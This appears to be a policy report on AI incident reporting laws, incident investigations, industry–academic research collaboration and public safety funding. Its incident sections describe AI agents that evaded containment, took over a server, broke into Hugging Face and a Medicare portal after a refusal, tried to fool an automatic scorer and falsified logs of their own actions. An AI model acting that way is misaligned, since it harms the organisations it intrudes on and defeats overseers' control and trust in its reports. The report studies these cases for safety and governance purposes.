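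Article 73 deals with AI products in sensitive uses, such as recruitment or medical devices. A provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must investigate the incident, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before telling the authority. That last rule would help researchers, because a quick repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. But Article 73 will have little to apply to until the main rules on high-risk systems take effect. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed those rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

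California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York's amended law closely follows California's.

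None of the four gives outside researchers a right to read individual reports. California exempts them from its public records law, so researchers there will have to work from the yearly summary.

### What voluntary databases can collect

Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database mostly from news stories, and anyone can read it or submit an entry. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for AI incidents. The American research organisation MITRE lets companies share anonymised accounts of AI security incidents with one another.

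News-based databases are good at collecting harms with a visible victim, but they can't include incidents inside a company until somebody reveals them. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at major AI companies, few of which newspapers would otherwise have reported. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log every such incident and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

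### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Its technical report gives these dates:

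| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training, agents start leaving one another notes on an internal server, and some reach the internet. A team at OpenAI notices part of this. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to the agents and advise that the test can continue. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the server. OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of it, makes repairs and resumes testing. |
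| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange notes and reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident. |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to suspect its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports. |

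The intrusion began two weeks after the June alert. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

Stopping the test in June might not have been enough, because when OpenAI did stop it in July, the agents found another route a day after it resumed. Some OpenAI staff had seen the agents exchanging notes in late May, but the people who made the July repairs didn't have this information, and the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand what was happening. The information failed to pass between two teams at OpenAI, a problem that no agreement with a government institute would have fixed.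 Supporters of collaboration usually worry instead about information that doesn't leave a company.

Contact between the two companies sped up the diagnosis. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the files that the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, and recognised the name of an OpenAI server. Within a day, the companies had good reason to think they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

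Public disclosure also prompted a competitor to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the attack, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is probably the case's best evidence that incident reports can speed up safety work beyond the company that made the mistake, although Anthropic had its own reasons to search because its models had also broken into outside organisations.

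### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate. They published four weeks later.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI described them as cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They could already generate the right answers, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Removing impossible tasks from the test might therefore help more than securing the answers better, which would do little about agents that already have them.

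Wijk and colleagues also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases they saw were small experiments. Still, the finding complicates the advice that testers should read every step an agent took, because the log of those steps may be wrong.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and their understanding improved with each visit. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by whether an agent had used the message board, and the investigators traced a sample of messages back to their senders to check that little was missing. They substantially revised their report after both return visits.

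Under the agreement, the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate, all of which other researchers would want to know. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, but the investigators reported that, except where they said so, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the law to require investigations of incidents above a set severity.

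There was also too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators found that it made errors and sometimes sided with the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without it.

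In response to the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. It found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use. This is reassuring about customer use, but it is weaker evidence about internal testing, where this incident and the one in Australia both began.

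### The Medicare breach

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its old records, where it found a breach from June. An internal agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after being refused access to some of the portal's data. The stages below use Canberra time and come mainly from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out these documents in order.

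| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From there to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The government therefore heard 83 days after the breach. The usual figure of 84 counts from 18 June, the date in the United States.

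OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The flaw let an outsider run commands on the server without a password.

The breach did little damage. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. The delay mattered mainly because it left the government portal vulnerable. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least 29 days before the government did, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, compared with two and a half years in the past, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards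 and criminal penalties*. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be about four days, still far less than 29.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to anyone. He said OpenAI had since learned to notify people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Services Australia had not detected it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would look into why.

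No independent researchers investigated the Medicare case the way METR and Redwood had investigated the earlier one. Australia's signals intelligence agency helped with the forensic work, and government agencies carried out a rapid review. Ministers published the review's 18 recommendations in November but withheld the full text, apparently for national security reasons. Outsiders know the timeline mostly because a senator asked for the correspondence. A safety researcher would first ask why the agent tried to get round a refusal, but outsiders know much less about that.

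OpenAI began monitoring training runs in real time, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. In the week before the hearing, it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Cutting the reporting delay from 83 days to two is impressive, but the evidence is a single later case that happened under intense political pressure.

### Whether a legal deadline would have helped

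The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged notification was at their discretion and said they would support a legal duty to notify.

A deadline like those in the American state laws would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell the agency within 15 days of recording the breach on 12 August, the agency would have known by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour deadline would have saved 26 days. Both deadlines run from discovery, so shortening the seven or eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach would have required better monitoring.

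California's definition probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The Hugging Face case is more arguable, because the agents tried to evade OpenAI's controls and falsify their logs. The European duty applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a research prototype that its developer never releases.

Lawmakers have reason to set the threshold high, since a duty to report every odd event would overwhelm a small office with paperwork. But researchers learn a great deal from near misses, which are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Australia seems likely to go further than California. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could heavily penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly or refusing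 independent checks of their models. The government had not yet settled the reporting deadline and expected to introduce legislation in 2027.

### Objections to incident reporting

Many organisations, including Services Australia, ignore reporting duties or comply late. Australian law already required the agency to report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator, but auditors found that it took 50 days or more to report 117 of the 165 breaches it disclosed between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. That record left the agency poorly placed to complain about OpenAI's 29-day delay. Supporters of a duty can reply that a late report is still more useful than no report, and that auditors could count the delays only because the duty existed. Penalties would make more difference if someone outside the company, such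 as an embedded evaluator, could compare its reports with its logs.

Fear of liability is harder to deal with. A frank report may amount to an admission of fault, and Australia is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model alongside its reporting duty. A company's lawyers would advise it to write as little as possible. The Australian review recommended some protection from penalties for companies that report on time, an approach that aviation has used for decades. The protection has to be limited, or a company could be excused for carelessness that caused an incident just because it reported the incident promptly. It could reasonably cover honest mistakes but not concealment or repeated neglect.

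Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and a detailed account of a break-in can teach others how to repeat it. California therefore lets the state see the full report and gives the public an anonymised summary. Anonymising may not work well with so few frontier developers. If one of five companies has had a widely publicised accident, readers will easily identify it in the summary, so officials will have to remove the details that made the report useful. Researchers with security clearance could read the full reports, but none of the current laws provides for this.

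Incident reports also need people to read and act on them. In the two 2026 cases, the alert at OpenAI on 27 June and the warning email to Services Australia on 10 September both led to little at first. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the skilled people were in the government's plan. The volume of data makes review harder. By the October hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The week before, it had said it was using about 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of records for past incidents. No public body could repeat that search, so developers will have to do most of the searching and officials will need to check samples. Britain, which has a capable testing institute, was only starting to develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents in October 2026,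 according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

### What supervised trials have produced

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The regulator sees faults as they appear instead of hearing about them afterwards, and the firm learns how the rules apply to its product.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs supervised trials of AI medical devices through a programme called the AI Airlock. It chose five technologies for a pilot that ended in April 2025, and a second group of seven followed that autumn. The pilot looked at problems such as how to explain a system's output to doctors, how to catch false statements by a language model, and how to monitor a product once hospitals are using it. The trials have not themselves changed the law, but the MHRA is using the results to prepare guidance, and they also inform a national commission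 on the regulation of AI in healthcare.

In December 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, announced the first participants in its AI Live Testing scheme, including Monzo, NatWest and Santander. Under the scheme, the authority helps firms work out how to assess AI systems that are close to being used with real customers. It has said it doesn't plan special rules for AI, so what it learns will probably lead to advice on how the existing rules apply.

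An older sandbox run by the same authority is one of the few with a measured effect. Cornelli and fellow economists compared firms that had entered it with similar firms that had not, and found that entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15%. This is evidence that supervision can reassure investors, but the study didn't measure whether it made the products safer.

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, originally by August 2026 and, since the Act was amended, by 2027. Firms that follow the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. When a firm leaves the sandbox, the authority writes a report on what the firm did and learned, which it may publish only if the firm agrees. Authorities must also publish yearly reports or summaries of them, so researchers should eventually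 see at least the general lessons. Spain started early and selected 12 high-risk systems for a pilot. In December 2025, it published 16 guides to complying with the Act.

These results are modest and mostly concern compliance. The participants volunteer, so they are likely to be more careful than the average firm, and the groups are too small to reveal rare failures. The British and Spanish trials also test particular products, such as a tool for reading scans. A sandbox for a frontier developer's internal agents would be quite different, and it would have to start before the product exists. After the events of 2026, such a sandbox would arguably be more useful.

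### Measuring pace when nobody knows the total

The number of incident reports a country receives can rise because AI has become more dangerous or because companies have become more honest about reporting. If developers reported 10% of 200 incidents one year and 40% of 100 incidents the next, reports would double from 20 to 40 while incidents halved. The same problem affects public databases. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before, but AI use and press interest in AI were also growing.

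Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A similar method can estimate how many AI incidents go undetected. For example, a developer's monitors might find 60 incidents in a set of logs and outside investigators might find 40, with 30 on both lists. The investigators would then have found half of the incidents that the monitors found. If they also found half of all the others, the total would be 60 × 40 ÷ 30, or 80. The two lists together contain 70 different incidents, so about 10 would be on neither list.

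The method assumes that the two searches are independent, which is rarely true here. Outsiders usually work from the company's own logs and look for the same obvious signs, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of the total is too low. An incident that leaves no trace in the logs will be missing from both lists. Even so, a low overlap would be a useful warning that many incidents remain undiscovered.

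Time intervals are more promising than incident counts, because researchers can measure them for each known incident without knowing how many others there are. The British government's central service for monitoring weaknesses in its systems reportedly cut the time to fix those weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That figure is close to the time from finding a problem to repairing it, one of the most important measures of speed for safety research. Nobody yet publishes an equivalent for AI safety faults.

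Recent incidents seem to come to light faster than older ones because those not yet discovered are missing from the average. If half of all incidents come to light after 10 days and the other half after 100, the true average is 55 days. But a calculation made 30 days after a group of incidents would include only the first half and give an average of 10. Similarly, a list of OpenAI's June incidents drawn up at the end of July might well have left out the Medicare breach. A fair comparison would follow each year's incidents for the same length of time, which would delay the newest figures.

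Researchers would need four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer noticed it, when the developer told those affected, and when a repair was working. Disclosing these dates would reveal few trade secrets. California's first yearly summary, due in 2027, could include the typical gaps between the dates without naming any company, if developers report enough incidents to average.

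## Publication records and interviews on how research reaches developers

A developer that discovers a fault in its model may not know that someone else has already found a fix. Outside research mostly appears in papers, and their author lists show who worked together. Researchers can use these lists to count collaborations between companies and universities over many years, whereas case records cover only a few partnerships.

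### The main routes

Writing a paper with outside researchers gives a company's staff a close look at a method. In return, the researchers may get access to models or computing power they couldn't otherwise afford. Such papers seem fairly rare at the top of the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between five leading AI companies and six American universities.

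The same researchers noted that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back. In *What holds AI safety together*, a group of social science PhD students mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Frontier developers were rather insular, and universities were at the centre of the network. A small group of people with several affiliations, who often switched between universities and companies in mid-career, held the network together. The students were still asking readers to check their data, so the map is provisional. If it's right, developers learn of much outside research through a few people, and would lose touch with a good deal of it if those people stopped moving. Secondments, in which someone works at a company for a fixed period and then returns, could add such links, provided the confidentiality agreement lets people use what they have learned.

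Access programmes let outsiders study a company's models without joining it, typically through the same interface that paying customers use. Strauss and colleagues complain that this access often hides the internal workings that matter for safety. They add that academic partnerships usually limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. METR got much better terms at Anthropic in 2026, but few university groups have METR's bargaining power.

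Developers also learn from one another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members voluntarily share information. As noted earlier, a trick that defeats one company's safeguards can also work on its competitors' models. The agreement could solve this problem by letting the company that hears of a trick first quietly warn the others. Developers outside the forum and independent researchers might not hear of it, though. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so it's hard to tell whether it has helped any company fix a flaw sooner.

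In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took a more direct approach and tested each other's models for signs of misalignment in a pilot exercise. Felstead argues that such tests can reveal blind spots peculiar to one company. A competitor's testers have skills and computing power that few other outsiders can match. They have no reason to flatter a rival, though they do have an incentive to dwell on its faults. Each company would also be reluctant to show the other a model it hadn't released.

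### From a 2017 paper to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the clearest example of safety research that ended up in a product. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of a system's attempts at a task and asked which attempt in each pair was better. They trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward when training the system. They wanted a way to give machines goals that people can recognise but find hard to write down.

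In early 2022, OpenAI reported using the method to make language models follow instructions. That November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. The idea therefore took about five years to get from the paper to a mass-market product. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research, including the 2017 paper, with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent.

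The example is limited evidence of how outside research reaches developers, because two developers did the original work together and nobody had to persuade a company to notice it. The method also made chatbots more useful, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to adopt it. A university team whose finding would only delay a release can't count on that incentive. A university's finding is also harder to trace into a product, because outsiders rarely learn which paper prompted a company to change a safeguard.

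### Who writes safety papers

The number of safety papers depends heavily on the definition. *AI safety*, from ETO, a research project at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 articles between 2019 and 2024 with an author at an American organisation. That is 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers machine learning conferences, counts only 954 safety papers in 2026. Comparisons between groups make sense only within a single count.

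The conference count, the newer of the two, rose from nine papers in 2019 to 954 in 2026. Five of the nine papers in 2019 involved a safety organisation or funder from the study's list, compared with 150 (16%) in 2026. The listed organisations published more every year, but researchers outside them accounted for most of the growth.

Measured by the number of results, safety research at these conferences sped up about a hundredfold in seven years. Close collaboration with developers can't directly explain much of that growth if most of the new authors had no tie to the established safety organisations. It may have helped indirectly, for instance by making the subject respectable. The growth also makes adoption harder, since a developer that relies on its staff's personal contacts will now miss most of the papers. It needs absorptive capacity, meaning people with the time and training to read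 papers by researchers they don't know.

### How often universities and companies write together

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) released from 2021 to 2025. Their data cover all AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about safety research. A language model classified papers as academic, industry or mixed based on the authors' institutions, and the researchers read a sample of those it couldn't classify.

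The number of papers it identified as mixed, meaning written by universities and companies together, rose from 2,528 in 2021 to 7,441 in 2025, but the number of papers of every kind rose too. If the unclassified papers divide in the same proportions as the hand-checked samples, the mixed share rose from about 26% to about 28%. With samples of only 50 papers a year, this difference could easily be chance.

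Maganur and Kejriwal also adjusted for team size, because a paper with 20 authors is more likely to include someone from industry than a paper with two. They calculated the share of papers that would be mixed if authors teamed up at random, then divided the actual share by that figure to get an index. If 80% of authors were academics and 20% worked in industry, random teams of five would include both kinds 67% of the time. If 30% of five-author papers were actually mixed, the index would be 30 ÷ 67, or 0.45.

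The real index was well below 1 in every major subfield. Maganur and Kejriwal take this as a sign of a continuing divide between institutions. Physical proximity would lower the index somewhat anyway, since people in any field mostly write with colleagues who work nearby.

 A comparison with biology or physics would show whether AI is unusual.

### What companies publish about AI in use

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Every paper had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley or the University of Washington. They used a language model to help sort the safety papers into eight categories from their titles and abstracts. They divided credit for each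 paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper.

They found that companies' safety research focuses on work done before deployment, mainly alignment and testing and evaluation. By their rough estimate, only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with systems in use. Universities did most of the prominent work on ethics and bias. Companies' papers were cited far more, averaging 78 citations per generative AI paper, compared with 22 for universities' papers.

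Strauss and colleagues also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' contained any. The table gives their counts by subject and the rate per 1,000 generative AI papers by each group.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 | Companies, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
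| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The companies' shortfall is almost entirely in medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, presumably because customers notice when a chatbot gives false information. Commercial incentives can evidently increase research on a deployment problem as well as reduce it.

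These figures cover only what companies chose to publish. Strauss and colleagues accept that developers revise their models in response to user feedback, and they cite reports that Google DeepMind may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words. The database had gaps too, and lacked proper data for OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Companies probably know much more about their deployed systems than the 4% suggests. But unpublished work does little for other developers or outside researchers, so the finding still matters for how fast the whole field learns.

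Strauss and colleagues want developers to provide tiered access to their usage records. Verified academics would get limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records by law. Companies and researchers would both need some protection from lawsuits. The incident laws described earlier don't provide anything similar for outside researchers.

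### Whether industry partners make scientists more productive

Companies pick promising projects to join, so a simple comparison of academics with and without industry partners would be misleading. Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2019), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, dealt with this by studying simultaneous discoveries, where separate teams publish roughly the same finding at about the same time. In September 2003, for example, the journal *Cell* published two papers on how a protein helps HIV leave infected cells. One team was purely academic and the other included scientists from Myriad Pharmaceuticals, but both then had the same discovery to build on.

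Bikard and colleagues found 33 such discoveries, reported in 72 papers, in which at least one team had a company partner and at least one did not. They counted the later papers in which each team's main academic author cited the original. Authors with an industry partner wrote 37% more of these, or nearly eight extra papers on an average of about 21. They had not been more productive beforehand, and their output on other subjects did not fall. Money alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because industry grants had no significant effect in a larger sample of 540 discoveries.

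Bikard and colleagues favour division of labour as the explanation, with the company handling the commercial side and leaving the academic free to do science. Their results fit this. The gain came from discoveries with high commercial potential (54%) and from work with companies more than ten years old (67%). Academics who worked with startups did no better than those without a partner. For discoveries with little commercial potential, the estimate was negative but not statistically significant.

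This is good evidence that contact with industry need not reduce open research, but I am wary of applying the 37% figure to AI safety.

The discoveries date from 1996 to 2008, come mostly from the life sciences and were all exceptionally well cited. The teams chose their own partners, so unmeasured differences between them could remain. The outcome was a count of papers, which doesn't measure how quickly anyone fixed a fault.

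Safety research also differs because the researcher is often studying the company's own product, whereas Myriad and its academic partners were both studying a virus. Finding that the product is dangerous is scientifically valuable to the researcher but may hurt the company commercially, so the division of labour could break down when the result matters most. It should hold up better for work like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which benefited both researchers and companies.

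A researcher could try the same method on AI safety, where separate groups often publish similar attacks or defences within weeks of each other. If one group had worked with a developer and the other had not, the researcher could compare how soon each developer adopted the defence.

### What researchers say holds them back

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about research with human participants, such as experiments on whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. They recruited mainly through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and asked respondents how often they did such research, how useful they thought it was and what hindered it. Such research provides the kind of evidence about AI in use that Strauss and colleagues found to be scarce.

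Respondents in every discipline valued these studies more than they conducted them. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), they rated lack of time the biggest barrier at 2.6, followed by funding at 2.3, finding participants at 1.8 and finding collaborators at 1.7. Ethics approval and worries about publication each scored about 1. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000.

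Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than governance researchers or social scientists did, and they saw less advantage in human studies than the social scientists did. If developers mostly hire technical researchers, they may overlook evidence about how their products affect people, even when it is freely available. One interviewee suspected that the AI safety community has a related prejudice and believes little of the good research has come from traditional academia.

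Interviewees wanted industry's large-scale data on real use and respected its researchers, but several doubted that what companies publish is neutral. A manager at a non-profit objected to the assumption that companies must be right because they employ the best scientists.

The survey is limited as evidence on contact with developers. About 71% of respondents worked in universities, only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and people who already liked human research were probably more likely to volunteer. Respondents were not asked to rate lack of access to a company's models or logs as a barrier, so the results can't show how much it matters compared with time and money. They do suggest that even with that access, many of these studies would not be done.

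### Competition law as an obstacle

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree to do. Felstead considers four ways joint safety work could conflict with it: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. Sharing a method for testing models seems fairly safe. Sharing incident reports is riskier, because a report may reveal what a company is about to release. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold is the hardest case, because it limits output even if the reason is good.

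In 2024 Anthropic asked for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation American law allows. Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action can deter companies even if their fears are unfounded. American agencies' joint guidance from 2000 until 2024 was that collaboration between competitors could benefit consumers. A European regulation from 2023 still treats joint research favourably, particularly when the partners bring complementary skills.

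Developers have cooperated despite the legal uncertainty. They signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement and carried out the 2025 cross-tests without waiting for the reforms that Felstead proposes. Anthropic's request shows that one developer found the law unclear, but not how many projects its lawyers stopped. There is little public record of projects that companies drop on legal advice, so the uncertainty could be preventing a lot of collaboration or very little.

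Felstead suggests clearer guidance from regulators and legal safe harbours, which are defined activities that companies could carry out without fear of prosecution. Large developers could use a broad exemption to agree on delays or standards that suit them and shut out smaller rivals. A narrow exemption could cover test methods and incident reports, while any agreement about release dates would still need case-by-case approval. Companies could also report faults to a government institute or an evaluator such as METR, which would pass them on to other companies without the commercial details. This would raise fewer concerns than direct contact between companies, though a careless intermediary can still help rivals collude.

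There is demand for an arrangement of this kind. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell security services and disclosed that they could profit from the paper's recommendations. This conflict of interest is more of a concern for the proposals on audits and attack testing than for the one on sharing information.

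### Whether industry contact steers research

Critics worry that researchers who depend on developers for models, data or future jobs will drift towards the questions developers want answered. Strauss and colleagues think this has already happened. They argue that commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk shaped the companies' agenda, which then spread to universities.

Older evidence from other fields gives some support to the worry about secrecy. Bikard and colleagues cite a survey of 210 life-science companies, in which 82% of those that funded academic research asked for results to stay confidential while they applied for patents. In a survey of 1,060 German academics, industry sponsorship raised the expected probability of delayed publication from 14% to 33%, and of a partial or complete ban on publishing from 11% to 35%. Sponsors' influence on results has also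 long been a problem in medicine.

It's less clear that industry explains what AI safety researchers study. Universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the high-risk subjects in Strauss and colleagues' search, not much more than the companies did. Academics may publish little on these subjects partly because they can't get the data. Strauss and colleagues found just 22 papers on how AI influences behaviour, and none dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots. Research on these subjects benefits from records of real conversations, which developers hold. A lack of contact with developers can therefore also steer researchers towards whatever they can study with a public model.

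The companies' interest in autonomous AI also looks more reasonable than it did in early 2025, when Strauss and colleagues described that interest as putting speculative future dangers ahead of immediate ones. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal while the company was testing or using them internally. Those events weaken the claim that research on models before release is a distraction from real harm, though medical errors and misinformation are still just as important.

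A university scientist may study alignment simply because she thinks it matters, so counts of papers can't show whether developers influenced her choice of topic. A better test would track researchers' topics before and after they began working with a developer, and compare any changes with those among similar colleagues who did not. It would also need to check whether the researchers became less likely to publish results that were awkward for the company.

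Intermediaries could reduce the danger in the meantime. Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could arrange for academics to use companies' data under independent ethical oversight, while keeping commercial interests from influencing which questions are studied. Public funders can play a similar role. AISI, for example, runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme to which companies also contribute.

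## Public funding of safety research and the natural experiments on research money

Public funders can protect researchers from commercial pressure only if they have money to give out. Governments spend fairly little on AI safety research. The amount looks larger in their announcements because ministers tend to announce it together with money for cyber defence, vaccines and computer chips.

### What governments spend

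10 Downing Street said Britain's 2026 Budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists a smaller total of £415 million for AI security: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". AISI's share is 24% of the larger total or 29% of the smaller one.

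Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Researchers could learn a lot from these investigations if the unit publishes its findings, but its main job is to respond to incidents.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period over which AISI's £120 million will be spent. An opinion column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, put the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. The new money would raise that by 60%, to £106 million, if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. In the United States, home of most frontier developers, CAISI gets $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

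Two British programmes combine public and private money. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced more than £27 million for the Alignment Project, a grant fund for outside researchers (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Canada had pledged up to $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR, 2025). The Cabinet Office promised £100 million for a new laboratory (*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

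| Programme | Amount | Period | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's regular budget | About £66 million | Each year | Testing and research | Mint |
| Addition to AISI's budget | £120 million | Announced October 2026, no period given | Testing, research and technical standards | HM Treasury |
| CAISSI | $10 million | Each year, as of November 2026 | Testing and standards | ABC News |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly from companies and charities | First round, February 2026 | Research grants | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
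| Canada's part of the Alignment Project | Up to $1 million | First round | Canadian research | CIFAR |
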